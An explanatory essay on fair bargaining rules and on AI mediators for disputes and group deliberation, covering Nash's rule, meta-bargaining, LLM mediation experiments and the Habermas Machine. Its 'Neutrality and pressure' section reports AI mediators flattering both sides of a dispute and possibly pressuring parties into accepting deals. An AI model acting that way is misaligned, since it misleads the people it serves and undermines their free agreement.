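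The method works only if the proposer knows about it and believes it. Refusing an offer of 4 costs the responder 4 dollars, so a person may not follow through. An AI agent whose program the other side can inspect could commit itself more convincingly. The responder must also know how much the proposer stands to gain, and a refusal has to be final. If the proposer could repeat the same offer once after a refusal, the chance of a deal would rise to 35/36 and the proposer would expect to gain 5.83 dollars. A mediator who persuades the two to try again the next morning therefore restores the incentive to make unfair offers.

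### Sets of fair outcomes

Scott Garrabrant's *Cooperative Oracles* (2017) formalizes Yudkowsky's idea. Each player has a fair set, which contains every outcome in which that player doesn't feel exploited. The players choose an outcome that is efficient among those in everyone's fair set. With a penalty of 0.1, for example, Ben's fair set contains the outcomes in which Ana gets no more than 60 minus a tenth of the amount by which Ben falls short of 45.

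The players' fair sets might have no outcome in common, so Garrabrant restricts them. Whatever the others do, each player must have some response that leaves them feeling unexploited. Any mixture of two such responses must also be one, and the responses must not change abruptly when the others' behaviour changes slightly. Under these conditions, Kakutani's fixed-point theorem implies that in some outcome, every player is responding to the others in a way that leaves them feeling unexploited, so that outcome is in every fair set.

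The theorem doesn't guarantee a sensible choice. For example, one player might always cooperate and consider every resulting outcome fair, while the other objects only to getting less than their partner. Both players then accept every outcome from full cooperation to complete exploitation of the first player, and all of these outcomes are efficient, so the choice among them is arbitrary. The method also treats outcomes as either fair or unfair, so it can't rank a slightly unfair outcome above a very unfair one.

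Another approach reduces what the parties lose when they fail to agree, without settling what is fair. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) imagine two AI assistants scheduling a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one owner and 1 to the other, the second slot is worth the reverse, and the third is worth 1 to each. If both assistants insist on their owner's favourite, there is no meeting. They could instead follow an instruction to take the third slot whenever their demands clash. Neither has to lower its demand or accept the other's idea of fairness.

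DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that a side never does worse by being willing to accept a fallback that gives everyone at least their worst payoff from any efficient outcome. The proof mainly assumes that the other side won't bargain harder in response. For Ana and Ben the fallback is (40, 0), which gives Ben nothing, and for two people dividing 10 dollars it is (0, 0). The guarantee therefore helps most when failed talks lead to something worse than no deal, such as a war. In his *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), DiGiovanni says the assumption needs more work, and that one of the paper's algorithms is open to exploitation because it offers the fallback unconditionally.

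### AI agents with different standards

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Riché et al., 2021) tests what happens when AI agents learn separately and then meet. In one of its games, two players repeatedly choose between two concerts and get nothing unless they choose the same one. One concert gives the larger total and the other the more equal result, as with payoffs of (4, 1) and (2, 2). A fair coin toss between the concerts has the largest Nash product, so the players' best choice depends on whether they want to maximize the total, equality or the Nash product.

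In the other game, a red player and a blue player collect coins on a grid. Some coins can be collected only if both players step on them together. Always collecting coins together gives the largest total but benefits one player more. Each player can also collect certain coins of their own colour without the other's help, so a standard that penalises inequality lets the worse-off player occasionally collect coins alone.

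The researchers used two learning methods that cooperate well in games with one obvious cooperative outcome, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma. One method accounts for how the other agent is learning. The other maximises a chosen measure of joint welfare and punishes partners for deviating from it. In the new games, separately trained agents with the same standard did slightly worse than agents trained together, and those with different standards did much worse. In the coin game, agents sometimes mistook a partner's different standard for cheating and punished it.

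Stastny and colleagues then built norm-adaptive agents, each with its own list of acceptable standards. When a partner seems to be following a different standard, the agent picks again from its list, and it punishes only real cheating. These agents came close to efficient results, and in the concert game they failed to coordinate only when their lists had no standard in common.

However, a flexible agent can be exploited. If one agent accepts either the largest total or the more equal result, and its partner accepts only the more equal result, they settle on the latter. Each owner therefore has a reason to list only the standard that suits them, but if both do, their agents fail to cooperate. The experiments also assumed that agents knew each other's payoffs exactly, which is rarely true in real negotiations.

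Language-model agents often avoid deadlock by conceding or splitting equally. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that GPT-4o agents tended to concede to win acceptance, while people held out more for fair exchanges. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), agents asked for identical amounts of a shared resource in 12.5% of rounds. About half of those rounds fell short of the best possible result because the agents had different projects and hadn't asked what the other needed. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) found that agents reached agreement easily but seldom reached deals that were both efficient and even.

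Agents' instructions also affect whether they agree. In *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026), agents agreed in 69.4% of 1,080 trials, and generally more often when they had fairness-oriented goals than when both were aggressive. These studies mostly concern bargaining style. *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026) comes closer to studying a disagreement about principles. In it, two agents debated how to allocate scarce resources among eight patients, and only one of them followed a given ethical framework. The paper argues that fairness can emerge from such debates, but when the framework gave priority to the worse off, neither agent's allocation did well by that standard.

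### Bargaining over the rule

Ana and Ben could try to agree on a rule instead of a schedule. Eric van Damme turned this into a game in *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* (1986). Each person names a bargaining solution. If the two solutions give different outcomes, neither person may get more than their own solution gave them, and both solutions are applied again to the remaining options.

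Ana's choice of the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule caps her gain at 72, and Ben's choice of Nash's rule caps his at 45. With these caps, her rule gives Ana about 65.5 and Ben about 40.9, which lowers her cap to about 65.5. Repeating this step gives (62.6, 43.0), then (61.3, 44.0), and the results approach (60, 45). Nash's rule gives (60, 45) every time, because removing the other options doesn't change its result. Ana therefore gains nothing by insisting on her rule.

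Van Damme proved that Nash's solution is the only one that is an equilibrium choice in every bargaining problem, among solutions that are efficient, symmetric and scale-invariant and meet a condition on attitudes to risk. Trockel (2002), in *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution*, obtained a similar result without restricting the bargaining solutions or the number of people.

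But this procedure repeatedly removes options, so it favours a rule that ignores unused options. *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* describes a different procedure, in which the egalitarian solution is the only one that is always an equilibrium. In the bargaining game in *Revising Claims and Resisting Ultimatums in Bargaining Problems* (Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn, 2014), players reach the Nash solution if they can't revise their claims and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution if they can make any revision. Anyone who knows these results can predict which rule a procedure will favour, so Ana and Ben would argue about the procedure instead.

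### Averages and lots

Averaging the two schedules gives (66, 40.5), which is still efficient. But Ana could claim that (120, 0) is fair, which would raise the average to (90, 22.5). If Ben then claimed that (40, 60) is fair, they would end up at (80, 30), whatever they really believed. Tossing a coin to decide whose standard applies gives the same results on average and the same reason to exaggerate.

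The mediator could limit the parties to a fixed list of rules. If the list contained the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules, Ana would do best by naming the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and Ben by naming the egalitarian rule, and the average would be about (61.7, 43.7). But someone has to write the list, and adding the utilitarian rule would let Ana claim (120, 0) again.

They could also start from (60, 36), where each gets what the other considers fair, and bargain over what is left. Ana could gain at most 12 more and Ben at most 9. Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule now both give each person half of that, for a total of (66, 40.5). This is again the average of the two divisions they consider fair. If Ana had claimed that (80, 30) was fair, they would have started from (60, 30) and finished at (70, 37.5), which gives her 4 more. Yudkowsky's scheme discourages exaggeration by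 leaving part of the gain unused, so dividing that part afterwards would reward exaggeration again.

### Agreeing before positions are known

Ana and Ben could have chosen a rule when they signed the lease, before they knew that Ben's gain would be limited to 60. They would have been behind a real veil of ignorance, with no self-interested reason to prefer one rule over another.

The evidence that this helps people settle is weaker than it once seemed. In a 1995 experiment by Babcock and others, people playing a plaintiff and a defendant were less likely to settle if they learned their roles before reading the case. Hippel and Hoeppner repeated the experiment in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (2019) and found a much smaller effect in the same direction. Their Bayesian analysis favoured the hypothesis of no effect.

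If people already know their positions, a mediator can ask them to argue against those positions. Babcock and colleagues had 49 pairs of business students negotiate over a $100,000 claim for a road accident. In some pairs, both students first listed the weaknesses in their own case. Of those pairs, 4% failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others. Telling people about the bias had made no difference in earlier research. A mediator could ask Ana to write down the best objections to the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, and Ben to do the same for Nash's.

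When neither person knows which rule will favour them, a coin toss between two reasonable rules is easier to accept, and exaggerating is harder because neither knows which way would help. They may still disagree about the rule, since Harsanyi and Rawls disagreed even about what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance. Companies that plan to let AI agents bargain for them could also agree on a shared standard early, before they train the agents and learn which side it will favour.

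## Can an AI mediator find a fair deal between parties?

Even if Ana and Ben agree on Nash's rule before their talks begin, a mediator can't apply it without knowing how much each of them values every possible agreement. Real agreements have many terms, and hardly anyone could assign a value to every version of a contract.

### From interview to draft

Mediator.ai, an online service that opened in April 2026, uses language models to estimate these numbers. Its developer, who posts as sanity, explains in *Mediator.ai* that language models are poor at giving a draft a utility directly but good at comparing drafts. The method has five steps:

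1. A language model interviews each party about what they want.
2. Using the interviews, a model compares drafts in pairs and judges which one each party would prefer.
3. The system turns these comparisons into an estimated utility for each draft.
4. A genetic algorithm searches for better drafts by keeping the most promising ones, then varying and combining them.
5. The system proposes the draft with the largest Nash product.

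Even if both parties are honest, each step can introduce errors. Comparisons between drafts give only a ranking, for example, and Nash's rule needs more than that. Suppose the model ranks every schedule exactly as Ana would. Her estimated utility could still be x, the square root of x or x squared, since all three put the schedules in the same order. If Ben's utilities are correct, Nash's rule then gives:

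| Estimate of Ana's utility | Ana's true gain | Ben's true gain |
|---|---|---|
| √x | 40 | 60 |
| x | 60 | 45 |
| x² | 80 | 30 |

The mediator could settle which estimate is right by asking Ana to choose between schedules and gambles, as in Nash's method. Another method is to repeat the comparisons and fit the Bradley–Terry formula to how often each draft wins. But when a language model makes the comparisons, the win rates measure how consistently the model picks a draft, which may depend on how clearly Ana explained herself rather than how much she cares.

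The disagreement point is even harder to estimate, because it depends on a prediction as well as on preferences. Ana may know exactly how much she values Saturdays but have no idea what a court would decide. Mistakes matter most when there is little to gain. Suppose Ana would really get 50 without a deal and Ben would get 45. Nash's rule gives (55, 48.75), which is slightly better for both. If the mediator estimates Ana's fallback at 38, it proposes (49, 53.25), which she refuses because 49 is less than 50. If it estimates her fallback at 62, it concludes that no deal is possible. When both fallbacks are really 0, there is much more to gain, and overestimating hers by 12 raises her share by only 6.

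Even with perfect predictions, the calculation can't determine which fallback is right, so someone has to decide. In an invented example on the service's website, Maya and Daniel run a bakery and have agreed to split the profit equally. Daniel still does the baking but has taken a second job, which pays the rent on their shared home, and Maya now wants 70%. The proposed deal gives her 60% at first and lets Daniel return to half if he recommits to the business. Some readers of sanity's post thought this just split the difference between a promise and a demand to break it. If the promise still binds Maya, the fallback is equal shares, and Daniel should accept 40% only if the other terms are worth more to him than the lost profit. If either partner can walk out, the fallback is a break-up, and 40% may leave him better off.

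Another reader objected that Nash's rule rewards a party who can veto something they don't care about. A third replied that powerful people wouldn't use a mediator that took away their power, but they may still sign a deal that leaves them better off than their fallback, as with Ana's stolen lathe.

Searching through many drafts adds another error, because a system that picks the draft with the highest estimated value tends to pick one it has overrated. If 100 drafts are equally good and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10%, the highest estimate will be about 25% too high on average. A system can also overrate a long contract by missing a costly clause. In a safety test in *From Chats to Markets*, a scripted buyer offered the seller the full asking price but added extreme clauses, such as a right to refunds for a century. The mediator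 can catch some of these errors by showing the parties a few pairs of drafts and checking whether they choose the ones the model predicted.

Finding a fair deal can still be hard even when the mediator knows each side's fallback. Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar (2026), in *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery*, trained a model to generate splits close to Nash's solution, with each side's fallback among its inputs. The model never gave any side less than its fallback. It scored 99.45% for closeness to Nash's solution on artificial problems, but only 88.67% and 54.24% on two collections of human negotiations.

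### Improving a deal the parties already have

A mediator can avoid guessing the fallback by letting the parties make a deal first, as the negotiation theorist Howard Raiffa suggested in 1985. The mediator then looks for a better deal, and the first one stands unless both parties accept the new one.

Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, tested an AI mediator with pairs of people negotiating the sale of a web domain. In one of two groups, after each pair reached an agreement, GPT-4.1 interviewed each person in confidence and drafted a replacement agreement. Both people accepted the replacement in 65 of 75 pairs. On seven-point scales, people in this group rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.64, compared with 4.90 in a control group without the AI, and its fairness at 5.55, compared with 4.84.

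The price stayed the same in 73 of the 75 proposals. The AI mostly added terms that the parties had left out, such as payment dates and who would handle the transfer. Settling the price first gives people less reason to hide information. A buyer with an urgent deadline for getting the domain would hide it while negotiating the price, but can mention it afterwards without paying more.

Earlier software for the same purpose did much worse. In a 2016 study of one such system, only 21 of the 163 pairs that had reached an inefficient deal improved it. People using that system had to reopen the negotiation themselves, whereas people using the AI only had to be interviewed and make a decision.

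However, acceptance doesn't prove that the new terms were better. The experiment had no objective score for the agreements, and the control group had no interview, so some people may have been responding to the attention or to the promise of an improvement. This approach also preserves any unfairness in the first deal. Suppose Ana and Ben had settled on the wasteful (60, 30). Nash's rule gives (70, 37.5) with that deal as the fallback, and (60, 45) with (0, 0) as the fallback. Both people gain from the revision, but Ben's poor first deal leaves him with 37.5 instead of 45.

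### Asking only for a direction

In *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities*, Gupta, Karabag and colleagues (2025) designed an algorithm that doesn't need the parties' utilities. The mediator needs only each party's favourite outcome and the direction in which that party would most like to change each draft. The mediator can estimate both by asking the party to choose between pairs of drafts.

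The obvious method would be to give every party an equal pull on the draft. But if one tenant wants to close at 8 and another at 10, their pulls cancel everywhere in between. A mediator who starts with 8:15 would stay there. Gupta and colleagues therefore make each party's pull proportional to how far the draft is from their favourite:

new draft = current draft + a × (d₁v₁ + d₂v₂ + …)

Here v₁ is an arrow of length 1 in the first party's preferred direction, d₁ is the distance to that party's favourite, and a sets the size of the step. When the draft is at 8:15, one tenant's pull toward 10:00 is seven times as strong as the other's pull toward 8:00, so the draft moves later until it reaches 9:00.

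The algorithm can find trades when there are several issues. Suppose Ana and Ben must decide what share of the week to allow noisy work and how much of a $1,000 fund to spend on tools. Ana wants no noise and no spending, while Ben wants noise all week and the whole fund spent. Each person's unhappiness is a weighted sum of the squared distances from their preferred outcome, with both issues measured from 0 to 1. Ana gives noise four times the weight of money, and Ben does the reverse. Their pulls on the deal cancel when they allow noise for 20% of the week and spend $800. Both prefer this to meeting halfway on each issue.

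Gupta and colleagues prove several things about the algorithm:

- Wherever it stops, no small change would help everyone. If each person's dissatisfaction is smooth and strictly convex, meaning that it rises faster and faster away from their favourite, the outcome is efficient.
- The order of the parties makes no difference.
- Any change to a party's utilities that preserves their ranking of outcomes leaves the result unchanged.
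- If there is only one possible stopping point, the rule also satisfies Nash's independence axiom.

The drafts provably converge under stronger assumptions: the options form a convex set with the efficient outcomes in its interior, dissatisfaction curves upwards at a rate that is neither too small nor too large, and the steps shrink at a suitable rate.

No method that uses only people's preferred directions can always find the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Suppose one person wants 0 and another wants 1, each person's dissatisfaction is the squared distance from their favourite, and having no deal gives both a dissatisfaction of 1. Both solutions are at 0.5. If the first person's dissatisfaction is instead the fourth power of the distance, the Nash solution moves to about 0.60 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution to about 0.62. The preferred directions haven't changed, so the new algorithm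 still picks 0.5. That is an advantage if the fourth power came from a bad estimate, but if the first person really doesn't mind small departures from 0, the algorithm leaves out something important.

The algorithm's result also depends on the units the mediator uses for each issue. If the mediator counted the tool fund in hundreds of dollars instead of thousands, Ana and Ben would end up with noise for 6% of the week and about $504 spent on tools. Ana would do better on both issues just because the units changed. The algorithm also doesn't use the disagreement point, so the mediator has to check separately that both people prefer the result to walking away. Exaggerating the strength of a preference doesn't help, but lying about a favourite can. If three tenants want to close at 9, 10 and 11, the algorithm picks the average, 10. The first tenant can move it to 9:40 by claiming to want 8.

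Finding directions from yes-or-no answers can take many questions. One test simulated ten investors sharing a portfolio of up to 50 stocks, with up to 1,000 rounds of changes. At 100 comparisons a round, each investor could face 100,000 questions. A language model could answer for them, but the mediator would again depend on the model's guesses about what people want.

### AI mediators in an angry dispute

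In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) tested AI mediators in a dispute over a basketball jersey. The buyer thinks the seller sent the wrong one, the seller blames the buyer for misreading the listing, and each has posted a bad review of the other. They can negotiate over a refund, the two reviews and apologies.

The researchers recruited 164 people to play the seller, while GPT-4o always played the buyer. Some disputes had no mediator, some had an untrained human recruited online, and some had an AI mediator. In the AI condition, GPT-5 mini decided when to intervene and GPT-5 wrote the messages. Both kinds of mediator could see how each side had divided 100 points among the issues.

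| Mediator | Disputes | Ended without a deal |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 47.3% |
| None | 59 | 54.2% |
| Human | 50 | 58.0% |

The differences are well within what chance could produce (p = 0.53), so the experiment doesn't show that AI mediators prevent impasses.

The AI and human mediators behaved differently. They could intervene after every message, and the AI suggested a trade-off at 38% of these opportunities, compared with 7% for the humans. A typical AI message proposed a specific exchange, such as returning a jersey for a full refund, with neutral reviews on both sides. The human examples mostly told both parties to compromise. Sellers' messages also became less negative after the AI intervened, with the average score falling from 0.24 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. But another language model assigned those scores, and its ratings of anger agreed only moderately with people's.

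The AI seemed to produce larger joint gains than human mediators when the two sides had different priorities, but the effect was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056). The analysis left out disputes without a mediator, so it isn't evidence that an AI mediator produces larger gains than no mediator. Trained professionals might have done better than the untrained human mediators, and a second human might have reacted differently from GPT-4o.

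### Larger gains and fairer splits

Joint gains also say nothing about who gets them. On average, sellers gave 38.9 points to avoiding a refund, 30.3 to getting the buyer's review removed, 15.7 to keeping their own review and 15.1 to receiving an apology. The AI buyer gave 57 points to a refund, 16 to removing the seller's review, 14 to keeping its own and 13 to an apology. A partial refund earns each side half of its points for that issue. In each deal below, both sides apologise and the buyer removes its review:

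| Outcome | Seller | Buyer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal, and nothing changes | 54.6 | 14 | 68.6 |
| Full refund, seller removes review | 45.4 | 86 | 131.4 |
| Full refund, seller keeps review | 61.1 | 70 | 131.1 |
| Partial refund, seller keeps review | 80.6 | 41.5 | 122.1 |

The deal with the largest total leaves the average seller worse off than if nothing had changed. Hale and Gratch scored walking away as zero for both sides, and from that baseline the deal with the largest Nash product is a full refund with the seller's review left up. If the baseline is instead what each side keeps when nothing changes, the partial refund has the largest product, and the seller gains about 26 points and the buyer 27.5. Zero was the right baseline for the participants' pay, because nobody earned a bonus after walking away, but in the story a seller who walks away keeps the money.

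More agreements don't guarantee fairer ones either. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) had language models bargain over a price. The models learned either only whether a profitable deal existed or both sides' exact limits. With four messages per negotiation, learning the exact limits raised GPT-5.1's agreement rate from 70% to 93.3%. But the average fairness score of those agreements, based on the Nash product, fell from 0.84 to 0.24. A 70–30 split of the gains would score 0.84, and a split of about 94–6 would score 0.24.

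In a trading game, agents that negotiated directly did better when they knew only how the other side ranked the goods. A mediator instructed to maximise the total gain came close to doing so when it had exact values. This supports giving sensitive details to the mediator rather than to the other party, though the instruction doesn't require the mediator to divide the gain evenly.

### Who chooses what goes to a vote

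With more than two parties, the right to refuse protects people from bad deals but doesn't get good ones onto the table. Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, had a language model play representatives of three groups. One representative asked for a plan, another chose the only plan to put to a vote, and then all three voted. In one game the payoffs were:

| Plan | Proposer | Requester | Third group | Total |
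|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | 51 | 58 | 60 | 169 |
| Offered | 77 | 33 | 71 | 181 |
| Alternative | 57 | 47 | 50 | 154 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 | 125 |

The requester voted against the offer, so everyone got the fallback. A record of the vote would make the requester look like the obstacle, although it had asked for a plan that would have helped all three groups.

In an earlier study, GPT-4.1 played 12 games with conflicting interests, each in two versions. Under majority rule, 15 of the 24 offers passed, and every one made some group worse off than the fallback. When all three groups had to agree, only two offers passed, and both helped everyone. Unanimity prevented the harm but left most of the possible gains unused, since every game included a plan that was good for all three groups.

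Ali then ran 60 games with Qwen3-Next-80B under unanimity. Telling the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan raised the number of mutually beneficial deals from 6 to 31. The voters never saw these counts. They accepted every offer that helped all the groups, and the group that stood to lose vetoed every other offer. But the counts only brought the proposer up to about the level of chance, since picking one of the four plans at random would have produced a mutually beneficial offer in half the games on average. Always offering the requested plan would have produced one in all 60.

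A mediator who controls the proposals could therefore help by putting forward a plan that benefits everyone, even if the strongest party doesn't offer it. The number of groups that benefit isn't enough to identify the fairest such plan. In the game above, the requested plan and the alternative both benefit three groups, but the requested plan's gains are 10, 16 and 18, with a product of 2,880, while the alternative's are 16, 5 and 8, with a product of 640.

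### Neutrality and pressure

A private interview can make a dispute harder to settle if the AI flatters each side. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments in which a total of 1,604 people discussed personal disputes with an AI. Flattering answers made people more certain they were right, less willing to repair the relationship, and more trusting of the AI. If Ana leaves her interview convinced that she deserves (80, 30), she is more likely to reject (60, 45).

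*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) uses the term "moral sycophancy" to describe a model telling both sides of the same conflict that they are not in the wrong. A mediator that interviews the parties separately could easily do this without either of them noticing. It would seem balanced because it treated them alike, but it would have pushed them further apart.

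Other biases favour one side. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a useful test for them. It presents each of 60 disputes in four ways, changing only which party is the user and whose story comes first. A mediator could run Ana and Ben's case through the same four versions before proposing anything. If Ana gets a better schedule whenever her account comes first, the mediator isn't neutral. The test wouldn't detect a bias against details in someone's story, such as their job or background. *ProMediate* (2025), which evaluates AI mediators in simulated group negotiations, warns that demographic bias could lead them to favour some participants.

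An AI mediator might also talk people into accepting a deal. Hale and Gratch's AI suggested specific deals far more often than the humans did, which could wear down a party who wants the argument to end. Yet almost half of the disputes it mediated ended with someone walking away, even though the seller then lost any chance of a bonus. In Yang and Nyarko's experiment, pairs could refuse without losing anything because their first deal remained in force, but 87% accepted, and it isn't clear how many people were deferring to what seemed like an expert recommendation.

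Advice from an AI can also make people less willing to accept an offer. In the trading games in *Choose Your Agent* (2026), people who used an AI adviser accepted 40.3% of the offers they received, compared with 49.8% for people who had access to the adviser but didn't use it. People chose whether to use it, so the two groups may have differed to begin with. The adviser also helped only one side, whereas a mediator tries to reach a deal that both sides accept. Ana and Ben could each ask a separate adviser to check the mediator's draft before signing, but they might end up without a deal if both advisers look for reasons to ask for more.

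## Can an AI mediator find common ground in a group?

Ana and Ben can each check a draft against what they want from the workshop. Larger groups often have to agree on a statement before there is anything to divide, as when a citizens' assembly considers whether to lower the voting age. The best-known AI mediator for this task is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind built and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments that tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

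### How the Habermas Machine works

A group of about five people gets a question. They never talk to each other, only to the machine:

1. Each person privately writes an opinion with reasons, about 65 words long on average.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements for the group.
3. A second, smaller model predicts how each person would rank the 16 candidates, judging by that person's opinion.
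4. The Schulze method, which compares options by chains of majority wins, combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner.
5. The machine repeats steps 2 to 4 to get a few winning statements. The people rank these themselves, and the Schulze method picks one.
6. Each person privately writes a critique of that statement. The machine uses the critiques to write revised statements, and the people rank those too.
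7. Each person says whether they prefer the first winner or the revised one.

Each question takes about 15 minutes. The second model learned from earlier participants' rankings to predict new ones, using the Bradley–Terry formula. The researchers chose the Schulze method so that nearly identical statements wouldn't split the vote.

### What the experiments found

In one experiment, 75 groups also had a human mediator, a randomly chosen member who got some training and a bonus for each statement the group preferred. People preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44% of the time. The machine's statements were longer (126 words vs. 105), but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. The human mediators were amateurs, and the comparison left out the critique stage, so it doesn't show how the machine would do against a professional.

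The critiques improved the statements. People preferred the revised version 64% to 68% of the time. To test whether they liked it only because they had put more work into it, the researchers also had people write critiques and then rank some revisions that used the critiques and some that ignored them. People ranked the revisions that used their critiques higher.

Groups also became less divided. The researchers subtracted the smaller side's percentage from the larger side's, so a group split three to two scored 20 and a unanimous group scored 100. The score rose by about eight points on average. In a group of five, one person joining the larger side raises the score by 40, so the average rise equals roughly one such switch in every five discussions. When people only read and rated each other's opinions, the score didn't change. But opinions also converged in the rounds where a human mediator's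 statement won, so the cause may be private mediation in general, not the AI.

To measure minority influence, the researchers used a text-analysis model to place every opinion and statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree". From these positions, they worked out how much weight each side's opinions had in the group's statement. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. Their weight was 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, so people in the minority gained from writing critiques. But this measures only overall slant, and a statement can lean towards the minority while leaving out the one condition they cared about. Outside raters saw no significant difference in whether the machine's and the human mediators' statements included the minority view.

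Finally, 200 people chosen to represent the British population discussed nine questions over three weeks. There was some evidence that opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five of them. Support for reducing the number of people in prison, for example, rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit didn't change.

### Is agreement the right aim?

Palomo Hernández argues in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025) that the Habermas Machine is based on a misreading of Habermas. On his reading, Habermas thinks people in a discussion should be open to agreement but don't have to reach it. The machine always produces a winning statement, so a group can't finish by recording that its members' positions are irreconcilable. Group members also never argue with each other, which many theorists consider the whole point of deliberation.

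The designers reply that people can endorse a statement without sharing one view. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) defines common ground as whatever people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they deeply believe it. A statement could record that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, and so set the agenda for the next meeting.

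That answers part of the objection. The machine can write such a statement, but the researchers trained it to win endorsement, and no step in the procedure tests whether the group has common ground. One remedy would be to include "we have no common position" as an option in every vote.

Other systems include disagreement in their results. *KITA AI* (Curto, 2026) describes language-model agents that debate a policy from the viewpoints of different groups. The system reports where the agents still disagree, who is affected and the reasons behind each position.

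An AI system can also prepare people to argue with each other instead of writing for them. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Revel (2026) ran an experiment with 1,173 Americans in 391 small groups. Some first talked with a chatbot that helped them think through their own views without steering them. Their discussions scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on a standard index of quality than those of people who hadn't reflected first, and 0.27 higher than those of people who had reflected alone. The benefit was largest in groups that disagreed. The index measures whether people justify their claims and respect counterarguments, so a group could score well without agreeing.

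### Why the machine uses rankings

The second model gives every statement a score for each person, so the machine could add the scores. A 2022 predecessor tried rules ranging from adding the scores to counting only the most dissenting member's score. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues give two reasons for using rankings instead. Adding scores assumes that one person's strength of feeling can be compared with another's, and it may reward people who exaggerate.

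The first reason is a good one against adding, but it doesn't rule out the Nash product, which needs no common unit. The product does need a disagreement point, and it is hard to say what that would be for a statement about the voting age. The second reason is weaker. Rankings limit how much anyone can exaggerate, but Gibbard's theorem shows that they don't remove the incentive to misreport. Someone could also write a more extreme opinion than they hold to change their predicted ranking. The designers acknowledge that the machine assumes people are sincere.

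Even sincere people may not get an equal say. If the model predicts rankings less accurately for people who write in non-standard English, their real preferences will have less influence on the simulated vote. The designers suggest showing people their predicted rankings so that they can correct any errors.

Rankings also leave out how strongly people feel, so a majority with a mild preference can overrule a minority that cares a great deal, as with the gym that two tenants hated.

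### Several statements instead of one

One way to protect minorities is to use several statements instead of one. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) proposes a slate, a short list of statements that together represent a population. If 100 residents discuss whether to close a street to cars and the slate has five statements, each statement must represent 20 residents. The slate fails if at least 20 residents would all rate some other statement, on the slate or not, at or above a certain level, while each rates the statement representing them below that level.

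If 80 residents want the street closed and 20 want it open, five statements for closing it would fail, because the 20 could point to a statement for keeping it open. One statement for closing it and four for keeping it open would also fail, because 60 of the people who want it closed would be represented by statements they reject. Four for closing it and one for keeping it open would pass, provided the 80 are happy with all four.

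A weaker standard would drop the requirement that each statement represent the same number of people. A slate with one statement from each side could then pass, even if one opinion were far more common. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025) calls such a slate highly misleading because it gives both opinions equal space. That paper also allows statements of different lengths and makes an opinion's share of the space reflect its share of the population.

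A slate describes the residents' views better than one consensus statement would. But the council can't both close the street and keep it open, so it can't decide what to do from the slate alone.

### A veto in proportion to numbers

*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) suggests that when a group needs a single text, every possible subgroup should get a veto proportional to its size. Its standard is the proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. A subgroup that makes up a fraction t of the voters can block a draft if all its members prefer the same set of other drafts to it, and that set contains a fraction greater than 1 − t of all the drafts. The core consists of the drafts that no subgroup can block.

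Suppose five tenants are choosing when music must stop, and the drafts say 8, 9, 10, 11 and midnight. Three tenants want the latest time possible and two want the earliest. The Schulze method picks midnight, because a majority ranks it first. Under the veto standard, the two tenants who want an early stop are 40% of the voters, so they can block a draft if they both prefer more than 60% of the drafts to it. They can therefore block midnight, their last choice. The other three are 60% of the voters, so they can block a draft if they all prefer more than 40% of the drafts to it, which lets them block 8 and 9. The core is 10 and 11.

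A language model can write endlessly many drafts, and nobody can rank them all. Chooi and colleagues therefore use a simple algorithm:

1. Have the model write a large number of drafts.
2. Pick a voter at random and remove the draft that voter likes least.
3. Repeat step 2 until one draft is left.

To see why this works, suppose some subgroup could block the last draft. That draft was still on the list whenever a member of the subgroup had a turn, so the member removed something they liked even less. The members therefore removed none of the drafts that the whole subgroup prefers to the last one, and the other voters must have removed them all. But the other voters have only a 1 − t share of the turns, which is too few to remove that many drafts.

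This argument covers the drafts and voters in the sample, so the sample must be large for the result to hold for everyone. With the five music drafts and four random turns, the algorithm ends at 10 or 11 only about 69% of the time. Chooi and colleagues prove that the number of drafts needed depends on the tolerance, which is the extra share of the drafts that a subgroup must prefer before it can block. The number doesn't depend on the size of the population. For a tolerance of 10 percentage points and 95% confidence, their formula gives about 10,800 drafts and nearly as many removals. They also prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

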